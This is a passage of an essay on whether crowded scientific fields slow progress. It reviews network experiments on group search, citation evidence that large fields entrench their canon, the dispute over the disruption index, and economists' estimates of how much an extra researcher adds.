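Winter Mason and Duncan Watts's *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012) reports 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people searched for the most rewarding spot on a hidden two-dimensional map. Players could see where their neighbours in the network had looked and how they had scored. Mason recruited players for this kind of game through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and in *Individual vs. Group Success in Social Networks* (2011) compared them to scientists searching for a cure. In the 2012 experiments, well-connected networks did "unambiguously better", even though the map had one main peak hidden among many smaller bumps, which should have suited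 sparse networks. Groups that shared information also beat people who searched alone.

Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, got the opposite result with a different task. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, their participants were 144 students at the University of Montpellier. The students worked in groups of six, and each had 72 trials to develop a remedy for a virtual virus by mixing three ingredients at a time.

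The six starting ingredients allowed 56 mixtures. One yielded a new ingredient, A1, and another yielded B1. Mixtures with A1 could lead to A2 and then A3, and mixtures with B1 could lead to B2 and then B3. A group needed both A3 and B3 to get any further.

In half of the groups, everyone saw all five colleagues' remedies after every trial. Each of the other groups was split into three pairs, and people saw only their partner's work until about halfway through, when members began to visit other pairs occasionally. None of the 12 fully connected groups discovered both A3 and B3, while 7 of the 12 partly connected groups did. If the arrangement made no difference, a gap that large would turn up only about once in 200 experiments. All seven groups then combined the two lines into something better.

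The fully connected groups were ahead early on. People adopted a useful new ingredient within two trials of its discovery in almost 70% of cases, so each group quickly settled on one approach and improved it. On average, these groups found their best remedy by trial 35 and made no further progress in the second half of the game.

Isolation did not always produce variety. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs happened to follow the same line. This is about what one would expect from chance, since three pairs picking A or B at random all make the same choice a quarter of the time, and three of the 12 groups did. In the other two failed groups, the pairs started on different lines, but after a visit the pairs that were behind switched to the line that was ahead.

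### Why the results differ

Derex and Boyd attribute the disagreement to the tasks. On Mason and Watts's map, any player can try any spot at any time. A group that has settled on a minor peak can still find a better one with a single lucky guess, so early agreement does little harm and fast sharing brings everyone up to the best score. In the remedy game, players can't reach later positions until somebody has made the earlier discoveries. Someone who has reached A3 and wants to try the other line must go back to the beginning and accept lower scores for many trials, and few people do.

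The best solution in the remedy game also combines two lines of work, so a group that keeps only one can never reach it. The better analogy for a scientific field depends on whether its rival approaches are different ways to reach the same answer or produce parts that someone will later need to combine.

*Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (Mason, Jones and Goldstone, 2008) reports an earlier experiment in which groups guessed numbers and saw one another's scores. The fastest network depended on the problem. When the scores had a single peak, groups found it fastest if everyone saw everyone else's results. When there were also good but lower peaks, groups found the highest one faster in a network of mostly local links with a few long-distance ones. People also converged on similar answers when a different answer was just as good, so agreement in a group is weak evidence that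 the alternatives are worse.

The task cannot be the whole explanation, though. Akçakır and colleagues simulated 16 agents on maps they built with Mason and Watts's method. When agents only copied their neighbours, a sparse network in which each agent was linked to one or two others did better than a fully connected one, as in Lazer and Friedman's model. When groups mostly copied, their best solution was worse than the best found by the same number of agents working alone.

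The result reversed when agents collaborated, which meant asking their neighbours what they would try from the agent's own position. Each agent can spot some moves that others miss, so having more neighbours to ask led to better results. Fully connected groups that collaborated first and copied later did well on both their best and their average solution. This suggests that Mason and Watts's players were doing more than copying, though the simulation cannot show what.

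Scientists sometimes follow the most common solution and sometimes copy the best performer, and this also affects which networks do better. In the simulations behind the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *What Makes Groups Successful?*, well-connected networks did better when members followed the most common solution, and sparse ones did better when members copied the best performer.

The experiment closest to real research supports sparse networks. Brackbill and Centola's *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (2020) describes 16 data-science competitions among specialists in statistics. In every trial, groups whose networks spread information slowly found better solutions than groups whose networks spread it fast. Their average solutions were better as well as their best ones, so a few exceptional members do not explain the result.

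Other work suggests that a single measure of performance misses part of the effect. In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) gave groups of 16 a problem that required them to gather information and interpret it. Groups connected in tight clusters gathered a wider range of facts but produced a narrower range of theories. A close-knit research community could therefore have very diverse findings but much less diverse explanations.

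### What short games leave out

The experimenters assigned people to groups at random, so any differences between groups beyond chance came from how the groups were arranged. The games show that good information can reduce discovery and that close contact can end a line of work too early. We can't learn much from them about how often either happens in science, because the designers chose the payoffs.

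The length of the game matters a great deal, for example. In the streetlight example, an explorer gives up 2.4 in the first period and gains 1.8 on average in the second. With a third period, the average gain doubles to 3.6, and exploring becomes worthwhile for one person. It's also worthwhile for a second person, but not a third, because there is a good chance that the first finds nothing. The group's chance of finding a 15 rises from zero to 36%. Research careers last for many periods, which should weaken the effect.

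Participants also knew that diamonds existed and how common they were. Geneticists working on a particular disease do not know whether there is a strong gene to find, and if there isn't, abandoning the search is the right decision.

The value of a ruby in the experiment is also fixed, whereas scientists who work on a decent approach often improve it or develop methods that others can use. Hoelzemann and colleagues checked the genetic data for one kind of benefit and found that a gene with a medium score for one disease was seldom a breakthrough for a related one. Their check did not cover techniques, which do not show up in a gene's score.

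Finally, copying takes almost no time or effort in all these games. A player who sees a better remedy can make it on the next trial, while a laboratory that wants to adopt a rival's method may need a year and a new member of staff. Derex and Boyd point out that small, isolated groups in the real world innovate more slowly and can lose skills that nobody passes on, so some contact is essential. In a later model, Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018, *Divide and conquer*) found that innovations accumulated fastest when a population was neither fully connected nor badly fragmented.

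## Citation records: what happens as fields grow

Players in the laboratory games could see everything their neighbours had found, but nobody in a field that publishes 100,000 papers a year can read them all. Researchers have to choose what to read and cite, and databases hold decades of their citations.

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, used citation records to test whether large fields replace their central papers more slowly than small ones. They analysed 90.6 million papers from 1960 to 2014 and 1.8 billion citations in Web of Science, a commercial database that divides research into 241 subjects. They defined field size as the number of papers published in a subject each year. They measured how unevenly researchers spread their attention over papers, but not how researchers divide themselves among topics, so a large field in their data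 may or may not be a crowded one.

### Why more papers might mean less turnover

Chu and Evans propose two mechanisms. The first is that reviewers and researchers who face too many papers interpret each new one by its relation to those they already know. A paper that doesn't fit is less likely to be published, read or cited, so authors present their work as an addition to a famous paper, which brings that paper another citation.

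The second mechanism, drawn from a physicists' model of a sandpile, is that new ideas interfere with one another. If grains fall one at a time and the pile settles in between, a single grain eventually sets off an avalanche across the whole pile. If the sand pours in quickly, many small avalanches run into one another and none gets far. A new idea likewise needs time to spread from the few people who first notice it.

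Chu and Evans derived six predictions. When a field publishes many papers a year rather than few:

1. a new citation is more likely to go to one of the most-cited papers;
2. the list of most-cited papers changes less from one year to the next;
3. a new paper is less likely ever to join that list;
4. the papers that do join it don't get there by gathering attention gradually;
5. a larger share of new papers develop existing ideas and a smaller share displace them;
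6. a new paper is less likely to be highly disruptive.

### What the citations show

The data agreed with all six. The figures below come from trend lines that Chu and Evans fitted across subjects.

| | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Year-to-year rank correlation of the 50 most-cited papers | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Median time for a successful paper to reach the top 0.1% | 9 years | under 1 year |
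| Share of papers with a positive disruption score | 49% | 13% |
| Share of papers in the top 5% for disruption | 8.8% | 0.6% |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the 50 papers kept the same order from one year to the next, and 0 would mean that one year's order did not help predict the next year's. So the ranking changes a lot each year in a small field but very little in a very large one.

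The same pattern appears within a single subject, electrical and electronic engineering. When the field published about 10,000 papers a year, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of its citations. At 100,000 papers a year, they received 16.7%. The share going to the less-cited half of papers fell from 43.7% to slightly above 20%.

In the largest fields, the most-cited papers keep their place because their citations barely decline. The top 1% of papers receive about as many citations each year as the year before. For papers just below them, annual citations fall by about 17% a year, and for those from the fifth percentile down, by nearly a quarter. At 17% a year, a paper with 100 citations this year would get about 16 in ten years, while a top 1% paper that also started at 100 would still get about 100.

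In a small field, a paper that becomes famous typically takes nine years to do so, as one would expect if people find it through other papers' reference lists. In a very large field, papers usually never become famous, and those that do get there almost immediately. This comparison uses only papers from 1980, so faster publishing can't explain the difference.

### Size or age?

Fields tend to grow as they age, so age could produce the same pattern. A young field might try many directions, settle on a fruitful canon, and then grow because the canon is fruitful. In that case, growth would not have caused the canon to become fixed. Chu and Evans concede that they can't rule this out directly, though they doubt that any early canon could be the best guide for many decades.

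In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans test how much of the effect remains after allowing for time. They compare each subject with itself and include the calendar year in the calculation. A tenfold increase in papers then raises the year-to-year correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. They can separate the effects of size and time because fields did not always grow steadily. In biochemistry and molecular biology, the correlation between year and size is only 0.32.

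Field size therefore still has an effect, but a much smaller one than it appears from the headline figures. On this estimate, a hundredfold increase in size would raise the correlation by 0.18, while the gap between 0.25 and 0.74 is 0.49. Well over half of that gap seems to come from the passing of time and lasting differences between subjects.

Chu and Evans followed individual authors in electrical engineering to test whether people cite differently because they entered the field when it was already large. When the field was ten times larger, a citation by the same author was about two percentage points more likely to go to a paper in the top 0.1%. The field's size when authors were writing mattered 16 to 30 times as much as its size when they started. That fits the idea that readers are overloaded, since even veterans who trained in a small field change their habits.

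Physics provides some independent support. Zeng, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Disruptive papers in science are losing impact*, studied 482,566 papers in the American Physical Society's journals and defined fields by the subject codes that authors choose. The top 1% of papers generally received a larger share of citations in larger fields, and disruptive papers there received fewer citations than the average paper. Before 1960, disruptive papers in these journals received more than average.

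The share of papers with no citations after two years has fallen steadily in every discipline examined in *The Gerontocratization of Science* (2024), even as the number of papers has grown exponentially. Longer reference lists probably account for much of this decline, because each paper now cites more work. An ordinary paper can get more citations than it used to but a smaller share of the total.

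### Does a fixed canon mean slow progress?

Chu and Evans wrote that the progress of large fields "may be slowed", and the hedge matters because their data don't measure progress directly. Their own best example suggests that a field can progress while its most-cited paper stays the same. The most-cited article in molecular biology dates from 1976 and has ranked first every year since 1982, yet they admit that one would be hard pressed to call the field stagnant.

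Marion Bradford's article describes a way to measure how much protein is in a sample. Biologists who cite it have usually used the method, and may be working on any question. Thousands of such citations each year would keep the article at the top of the list even if the biology changed completely. When a field's most-cited papers describe methods, they are a poor indicator of whether its ideas are changing, although papers that present theories might be a better one.

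The breadth of the subjects also matters. A speciality within biochemistry could replace its central papers every five years without any of them being cited enough to enter the list for biochemistry as a whole. Chu and Evans acknowledge this, and reply that Web of Science subjects correspond closely to real journals and departments, which shape what students read and who gets promoted. This is true, but it concerns careers more than where discoveries happen. Chu and Evans could not test smaller fields because they lacked a good enough method for sorting papers into them.

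They also cite falling research productivity as a sign that something is wrong. That evidence shows that a given gain takes more effort across the economy, which would also happen if discoveries were simply getting harder.

Chu and Evans's last two predictions bear more directly on progress because they concern whether new papers displace old ones. But both predictions depend on a measure that researchers have disputed ever since.

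### How the disruption index works

Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith devised the disruption index in 2017 for patents, and others soon applied it to papers. It starts from a focal paper and the sources that the paper cites, and sorts later papers into three groups:

- i is the number that cite the focal paper but none of its sources;
- j is the number that cite the focal paper and at least one of its sources;
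- k is the number that cite at least one of the sources but not the focal paper.

The index is (i − j) / (i + j + k), where i is the number of later papers that cite only the new paper, j is the number that cite both it and its sources, and k is the number that cite only the sources. It is 1 if all these later papers cite only the new paper, and −1 if they all cite both.

With i = 6, j = 4 and k = 10, the score is 2/20 = 0.1. Suppose the paper had listed more sources, and 20 more later papers cited at least one of the added sources without citing the paper itself. Then k is 30 and the score is 2/40 = 0.05. In both cases ten later papers cite the paper and six of them cite none of its sources, but the score has halved. At k = 70 it is 0.025, which would put the paper just outside the top 5% by Chu and Evans's cut-off of 0.0256.

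Longer reference lists also raise j. Suppose each paper that cites the focal paper has a 5% chance of citing any given one of its sources. With 10 sources, the chance of citing at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%, which gives the 6 and 4 above. With 30 sources it is 79%, so about 2 of the ten citing papers fall in group i and 8 in group j, and the score turns negative. The rise in j is a more serious problem than the rise in k for Chu and Evans's fall from 49% to 13%, because they counted papers that score above zero, and only j can change the sign of a score.

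Reference lists can differ greatly in length. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA cited 6 works and scores 0.96 on the disruption index, while the 2001 paper on the human genome cited 452 and scores −0.017. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli object to comparing the two as if they differed only in originality (*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, 2024).

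Researchers still dispute how strongly the length of a paper's reference list affects its score in practice. In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) examined 47 million papers and found that the average score fell steeply as reference lists lengthened, went below zero at about 11 references, and levelled off near zero beyond about 30. A reply, *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026), reports no consistent trend among papers with the same number of authors.

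### Has science become less disruptive?

The largest argument over the index concerns a paper that Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Funk published in *Nature* in 2023. They computed scores for about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. According to *Below the Surface*, the average score fell by about 90% for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by 80% for patents between 1980 and 2010. The finding reached congressional hearings and hundreds of news reports. It concerns time, not field size, but if the decline is a measurement error, the last two of Chu and Evans's predictions are also in doubt.

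In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) began with papers that have no recorded references. Later papers cannot be counted as citing such a paper's sources, so j and k are zero. Once a later paper cites it, its score is i/i = 1, the maximum. The 2023 data contained 972,161 papers that scored exactly 1. The averages included these papers, but a fault in the plotting software left them out of the published histograms.

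These were only 4.3% of the papers, but they dominate the result. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, the reply by Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), gives the average paper's score as 0.040. A group of 4.3% of papers that each score 1 would contribute 0.043 to that average, so the other 95.7% must average almost exactly zero. When Holst and colleagues removed the group, the decline for papers almost disappeared, and the decline for patents shrank considerably.

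They also checked the original documents for a random sample of 100 papers and 100 patents that had no recorded references. They found references in 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents, so most of these entries were database errors. Because such entries were more common in earlier years, the average disruptiveness score would fall as record-keeping improved, even if nothing changed in science. If 10% of a field's entries wrongly scored 1 in 1950 and 2% did in 2000, and everything else averaged zero, the field's average score would drop from 0.10 to 0.02.

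In their reply, Park and colleagues object to the critics' data. Holst and colleagues sampled papers from SciSciNet, a free database with almost three times as many works without references as the 2023 study's sources. About a fifth of the works that Park and colleagues could match there were not research. The critics' data included obituaries, book reviews, *The Cat in the Hat Comes Back* and 456 *For Dummies* guides, which have no references to record. Of the 100 sampled papers, 48 were also in Web of Science, which had properly recorded the references of 45.

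That answers the sampling exercise well but the main point less well, because the papers scoring 1 also accounted for the decline in Web of Science, the database that Park and colleagues used. They defend keeping papers without references by arguing that some foundational work, such as the 1935 paper by Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen on quantum entanglement, has no precedent to cite. The critics could not see which Web of Science papers lacked references, so they removed every paper that scored 1, and some of those may have been truly disruptive.

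Park and colleagues also reran the analysis on SciSciNet's precomputed disruption scores, which leave out works without references. The average paper's score still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. Using their own data and the critics' statistical model, they found a fall of 0.082, about the gap between an average paper and a Nobel Prize-winning one. Holst and colleagues had concluded from the predictions of the same kind of model that the decline in papers' scores had disappeared.

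Statistical significance can't settle this, since almost any difference is significant in a sample of 22 million papers. Percentiles don't help much either, because they make a small shift look dramatic. Most scores are so close to zero that a change of 0.082 moves a middling paper to the 93rd percentile. The first round of the dispute shows only that faulty records explain a good part of the original decline, and that some decline remains after removing them.

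### Longer reference lists

Better records would not answer the objection by Petersen and colleagues, which concerns citation inflation. Authors cite more works than they used to, and there are more papers citing them. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020. As reference lists lengthen, k grows in proportion while i and j for any one paper do not, which pulls scores toward zero regardless of any change in originality.

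Petersen and colleagues tested their claim that longer reference lists lower the score by comparing two kinds of article published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* between 2011 and 2015, standard printed articles and longer online-only ones. The two kinds were nearly indistinguishable except for their length and number of references, and the comparison supported the claim. They then analysed 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015, controlling for the length of the reference list, and found the trend over time to be "at the level of noise".

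The steepest part of the decline came between 1945 and 1990, before the data in this analysis begin, as Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* They add that the analysis leaves out papers with fewer than 10 references or more than 1,000 citations, where one might expect to find disruptive work. Reference lists were also lengthening before 1990, so citation inflation is a plausible explanation of the earlier decline, but this analysis can't show how much of that decline it explains.

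Park and colleagues tried to get around the problem with a version of the index that drops k. They compared scores from real citations with scores from networks in which the citations had been shuffled. The real score declined, while the shuffled one stayed flat. But the flat line was more or less guaranteed, because shuffling removes nearly all cases in which a paper cites both another paper and its sources, so j is close to zero and the score is close to 1 in any year.

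### The 2026 exchange

*Nature* published the critique and the reply on the same day in August 2026. The critique's title had become milder before publication, changing from artefacts that "are the hidden drivers" of the decline to artefacts that "can partially drive" it. VUB (2026), the Brussels university where most of the critics work, quotes one of them, Vincent Ginis, as saying that almost the entire decline disappears after correction, but that this does not show science is becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, Park's business school, reports his reply that the decline remains with the critics' own data and model. According to The Economist, the two sides also disagree about whether the critics reconstructed the Web of Science data properly.

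Wu and colleagues have also compiled the most comprehensive review so far, an inventory of 105 studies, most of which report a decline. Park, Leahey and Funk are three of its five authors. The team searched papers that cite four well-known articles on disruption, two of which are partly or wholly their own. This is a reasonable way to find research on the topic, but it favours people who already use the index. Many of the studies also rely on the same few databases, so the inventory contains considerably fewer than 105 separate pieces of evidence.

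The most useful items in the inventory don't rely on citations, so missing references can't distort them. One measures disruptiveness from the wording of US patents and shows that it had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others track how often new firms displace old ones, or how much new car models differ from earlier ones. But these items are mostly about products and firms, and the inventory also includes Japanese woodblock prints, so they are a limited guide to progress in a field like physics.

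The index may not even pick out disruptive papers. Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026), in *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, tested eight versions on 10.7 million papers, measuring how often each scored a prize-winning or otherwise honoured paper above one drawn at random. Averaged over five sets of honoured papers, the standard index did so 47% of the time, slightly below chance. It did best on Turing Award papers, at 63%, and put *Science* magazine's breakthroughs of the year ahead only 25% of the time. A plain citation count scored 95%. None of the eight versions passed both main tests: beating chance and adding information beyond the citation count.

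This does not prove the index wrong, because prizes go to important work, which need not be disruptive, but it does weaken the comparison of the measured decline with the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. Two other criticisms bear on crowding. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, show that the index gives conflicting scores to papers announcing the same discovery at about the same time, and crowded fields should produce more such papers. *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) describes an argument by Jens Newig and thirteen co-authors that high scores in the social sciences often reflect relabelled ideas, missing citations and subfields that ignore one another. If so, a field could score as more disruptive because it is more fragmented.

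The faults in the disruption index don't affect Chu and Evans's evidence that the canon hardens, because their first four predictions don't use the index. Their finding that large fields produce proportionally fewer disruptive papers is much less secure. Both faults would tend to exaggerate it, because fields are mostly small in their early years, when reference lists were shorter and probably less completely recorded.

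### The case for more papers

American Scientist's *The Case for Quantity in Science Publishing* (2025) argues against the conclusion many scientists draw from such findings, that researchers should publish less. It argues that nobody can tell in advance which results will matter. For example, 1990s research on the venom of the Gila monster, a lizard, helped produce today's weight-loss drugs. The essay cites work by Roberta Sinatra and colleagues, who found that a scientist's most influential paper is equally likely to come at any point in the sequence of their publications. A scientist who publishes half as many papers therefore has fewer chances of a great one, and no reason to expect those papers to be better.

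More papers also mean more replication attempts and more people looking for weaknesses in an idea. Laboratories that do a lot of one thing get better at it and spread the cost of expensive equipment over more results. These benefits come from crowding as much as from the number of papers, since they are greatest when many people work on related questions.

The essay also disputes that scientists are writing more than they used to, citing Daniele Fanelli and Vincent Larivière's finding that individual publication rates did not meaningfully increase over a century. If that is right, fields have grown mainly because more people work in them, and asking each person to write less would not address the cause.

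All of this concerns how many good ideas scientists produce, while Chu and Evans ask whether anyone notices them. The essay barely addresses how a reader would find the one important paper among 100,000. Chu and Evans don't recommend cutting output, which they think may be impossible. They warn that limiting quantity without other changes could push people toward safe work close to the canon. They would prefer that leading journals reserve space for work that owes less to the canon, and that universities reward a few deep papers over many shallow ones.

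Their own figures allow a rough comparison of the two views, if the disruption index is taken at face value. In a field with 1,000 papers a year, 8.8% are highly disruptive, or 88 papers. At 10,000 papers the share is 3.6%, or 360 papers, and at 100,000 it is 0.6%, or 600. Larger fields still produce more disruptive work in total, as the defenders of quantity would expect, but a hundred times as many papers yield only about seven times as many highly disruptive ones. Li and colleagues (2025), one of the studies that Wu and colleagues list, found a similar trend over time. The share of papers with a positive disruption score fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers each year stayed about the same.

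At the small-field rate, a hundred fields of 1,000 papers each would produce 8,800 highly disruptive papers, almost 15 times as many as one field of 100,000. This is a strong argument for sending people into new areas only if small fields have a higher rate because they are small. If the rate is higher because the fields are young, or because their papers have short reference lists, splitting up electrical engineering would not produce more disruptive papers.

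## Productivity estimates: what an extra researcher adds

In Chu and Evans's figures, a hundred times as many papers yield only about seven times as many highly disruptive ones. Economists would express that as an exponent of about 0.42, since 100^0.42 is roughly 7. They call the exponent λ, and it comes from the idea production function, an equation that the growth economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

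growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × L^λ

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and θ is a constant. The term A^(−β) represents how hard new ideas have become to find. If β is positive, each further percentage gain takes more work than the last. λ measures the separate effect of having more people look for ideas at the same time.

Doubling the number of researchers raises output by 19% if λ is 0.25, by 41% if it is 0.5 and by 100% if it is 1. When λ is below 1, economists say researchers are "stepping on toes", and the newest researcher adds only λ times as much as the average one. For example, with λ at 0.5, 100 researchers produce 10 units, or 0.1 each, but the 101st adds about 0.05.

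### Dividing 100 researchers between two areas

λ also affects how a field should divide its people. Suppose 100 researchers can work in two areas, and output in each is the square root of the number of people there (λ = 0.5). If the areas are equally fertile, an even split yields 2 × √50 = 14.1 units, against 10 with everyone in one area.

If one area produces twice as much as the other with the same number of researchers, the best split of 100 researchers is 80 to 20, which yields 2 × √80 + √20 = 22.4 units. Putting everyone in the better area yields 20. At 80 to 20, an extra researcher would add 0.11 units in either area, so moving anyone would not raise total output. Output per researcher is also the same in both areas, so researchers who share credit equally would have no reason to switch.

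In general, the best ratio of researchers in the two areas is the ratio of the areas' fertilities, raised to the power 1/(1 − λ). In the next table, one area is always twice as fertile as the other, and λ varies.

| λ | Gain from doubling the workforce | Best split | Best split, compared with everyone in the better area | Even split, compared with everyone in the better area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
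| 0.25 | 19% | 72 and 28 | +28% | +26% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 80 and 20 | +12% | +6% |
| 0.8 | 74% | 97 and 3 | +0.6% | −14% |
| 1 | 100% | 100 and 0 | 0 | −25% |

Putting most of the money into one area can therefore be right, but putting all of it there is a mistake whenever λ is below 1, and the size of the mistake depends on λ. When λ is 0.25, a funder who doesn't know which area is better can get nearly all of the available gain by splitting the money evenly. When λ is 0.8, the neglected area hardly matters.

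The rule against putting every researcher in one area follows from the formula, in which the first person to enter an empty area always adds more than anyone who comes later. The rule fails for an approach that needs 15 people before anything works.

### Estimates of λ

Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, pooled published estimates of how research output responds to research effort, and found an average elasticity of around 0.2. At that value, doubling the number of researchers would raise output by only 15%, and doubling output would take 32 times as many researchers. They also found some evidence of publication bias, so the published estimates may not be representative. Estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research effort by labour, and lower in studies that covered only rich countries.

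*Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of estimation methods by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), gives reasons to distrust any single figure. They fitted the equation to US data for 1948 to 2014 and got a λ of 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82. The 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to nearly 3, which includes every value in the table above. They could not reject the hypothesis that the number of researchers has no effect on productivity growth.

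The national figures can't show how much researchers get in one another's way, because the number of researchers and productivity both rose smoothly, by 5.15% and 1.41% a year. If both grow at constant rates, the equation only requires that λ × 5.15 = β × 1.41. A λ of 1 with a β of 3.65 fits, and so does a λ of 0.25 with a β of 0.91. In the first case, researchers don't get in one another's way and ideas quickly get harder to find. In the second, they get in one another's way a great deal and ideas slowly get harder to find. Erdil and colleagues calculate that the close correlation between the two series reduces 66 yearly observations to the equivalent of about three.

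They had more success with Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test each proposed change by playing games. The number of tests per day varied enough to separate the two effects, and they estimated λ at 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08. At that value, doubling the number of tests per day would speed up improvement by about 31%. This estimate is much better but narrower, because it is based on the number of tests rather than the number of people.

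Estimates depend on which workers are counted, even when the data are good. Erdil and colleagues point out that the effort behind chess programs could be measured by the number of people working on the leading programs or on game-playing software worldwide. In a new field, the narrow count often grows much faster because it starts from a lower base. If progress speeds up by 50% while the narrow count grows tenfold and the broad one doubles, and difficulty is unchanged, the narrow count gives a λ of 0.18 and the broad one gives 0.58.

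### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Much of this work responds to *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which divided growth in various technologies by the number of researchers working on them. It found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. According to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, the paper also found that US crop yields grew by a steady 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research effort on them grew between sixfold and 24-fold.

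Dividing by the number of researchers assumes that λ is 1, which attributes the whole decline to ideas getting harder to find. If λ is 0.5, an 18-fold increase in researchers raises effective effort only 4.2-fold. Ideas would then have become 4.2 times harder to find, and the remaining factor of 4.2 would come from so many people working at once. If λ is 0.2, ideas would have become 1.8 times harder to find, and crowding would account for the remaining factor of 10. The chip figures are therefore consistent with very little crowding or a great deal of it.

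"Researchers" also has a special meaning here. Clancy, in an OECD review that is also titled *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, explains that Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by scientists' wages. The result is the number of scientists the money could have hired, even though some of it went on equipment.

Clancy found that people on both sides of the dispute largely agree about the data but disagree about how to measure progress. Between 1980 and 2008, US corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year with roughly constant research effort, which was 1.5% growth at the start and 1.0% at the end. Bloom and colleagues would count this as a decline, while their critics would call it steady progress. Other critics, including Alexey Guzey and Eric Rischel, argue that progress comes mostly from inventing new kinds of technology rather than improving old ones. Clancy replies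 that Bloom and colleagues found the same decline in medicine, where new technologies such as antibiotics, chemotherapy and gene therapy followed one another.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) present the most substantial recent challenge in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They linked US patents to census records on all private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. They measured ideas by counting patents, whereas Bloom and colleagues had inferred them from growth. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017. The decline that earlier economists had found appears only among publicly listed firms.

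They also estimated how a firm's patents respond when it spends more on research. The exponent on research spending rose from 0.26 to 0.48, so a firm that doubled its spending could expect about 20% more patents at the start of the period and 39% more by the end. Sales per worker still grew faster at firms whose stock of patents grew faster, but the part of sales-per-worker growth that patents don't explain weakened.

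This is good evidence against a general collapse in inventiveness, at least for inventions that firms patent, but weaker evidence about crowding. An exponent for one firm is not λ for a whole field, because a firm that spends more may win patents that a rival would otherwise have got. The patent office also grants only one patent per invention, so a team that loses the race adds to spending but not to the number of patents. Fort and colleagues say that the estimates are not causal and that patents represent only some ideas. Asterisk, describing a 2025 version of the paper, adds that the stock market's valuation of the average patent has fallen, and attributes this to markets rewarding inventive firms less than they used to.

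*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) counts at least five measures of research productivity and notes that they don't move together. That seems true of the whole literature, and it leaves λ as uncertain as before.

### How often two teams make the same discovery

Duplication is the most obvious way for researchers to step on one another's toes, and it can be counted directly. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews the attempts:

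- In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academic scientists and mathematicians, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once. Only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project, which suggests about 2.5% of projects in all.
- Two or more teams were working independently on 2.9% of the protein structures that Hill and Stein studied, from 1999 to 2017.
- The US patent office ruled on 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first between 1998 and 2014, against about 6.3 million patents, or 0.02%.

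Counting papers with similar content can exaggerate the rate of simultaneous discovery. Kim and colleagues checked 80 highly cited papers that their method had flagged as possible simultaneous discoveries. In 34, the authors acknowledged that an independent team had the same result, but in another 30, the same authors had spread one finding over several papers.

Duplication is much more common where people expect a big result. The most popular group of proteins in Hill and Stein's data attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins that several teams had solved got 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for papers on other proteins.

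Clancy uses these rates to make a rough estimate of how long an idea would go unpublished if its discoverer gave up. If the chance that someone else publishes it is 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will have done so after 20 years. At 10% a year, Clancy's guess for important ideas, the chance is 12%. Crowding thus wastes effort on ideas that everyone can see are important, but it also makes it fairly certain that someone will find them. Ideas whose importance nobody recognises beforehand are the most likely to go undiscovered.

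Evidence from separated scientific communities provides some support. When the First World War cut scientists off from colleagues on the other side, the topics of their papers drifted further apart each year. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians built up subfields that Americans had barely touched. In 1990, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis said that a problem had stumped him for 20 years and that he had asked everyone in America who might help. He said Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

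A duplication rate of 3% can't by itself produce a λ of 0.5, let alone 0.2. If λ is 0.5, then when a field doubles in size, the added researchers contribute 59% less than the original ones did. Duplication counts miss projects that researchers dropped when a rival's paper appeared, and work that overlaps without being identical, but much of the shortfall probably has causes other than duplication.

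Newcomers may be less productive than the people already there. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, asked US professors how much salary they would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties, and used the answers to estimate how productive the professors believed themselves to be. By this measure, a researcher at the 90th percentile of a major field was about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th, and in narrower fields the ratio was about 29. The questions were hypothetical, and Bertolotti and colleagues treat the spread as an upper bound. But even if the true spread is a tenth as large, what an extra researcher adds depends far more on who joins than on whether λ is 0.4 or 0.5.

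### From a country to a paradigm

There are several reasons not to apply the average of 0.2, or Stockfish's 0.39, to one crowded paradigm.

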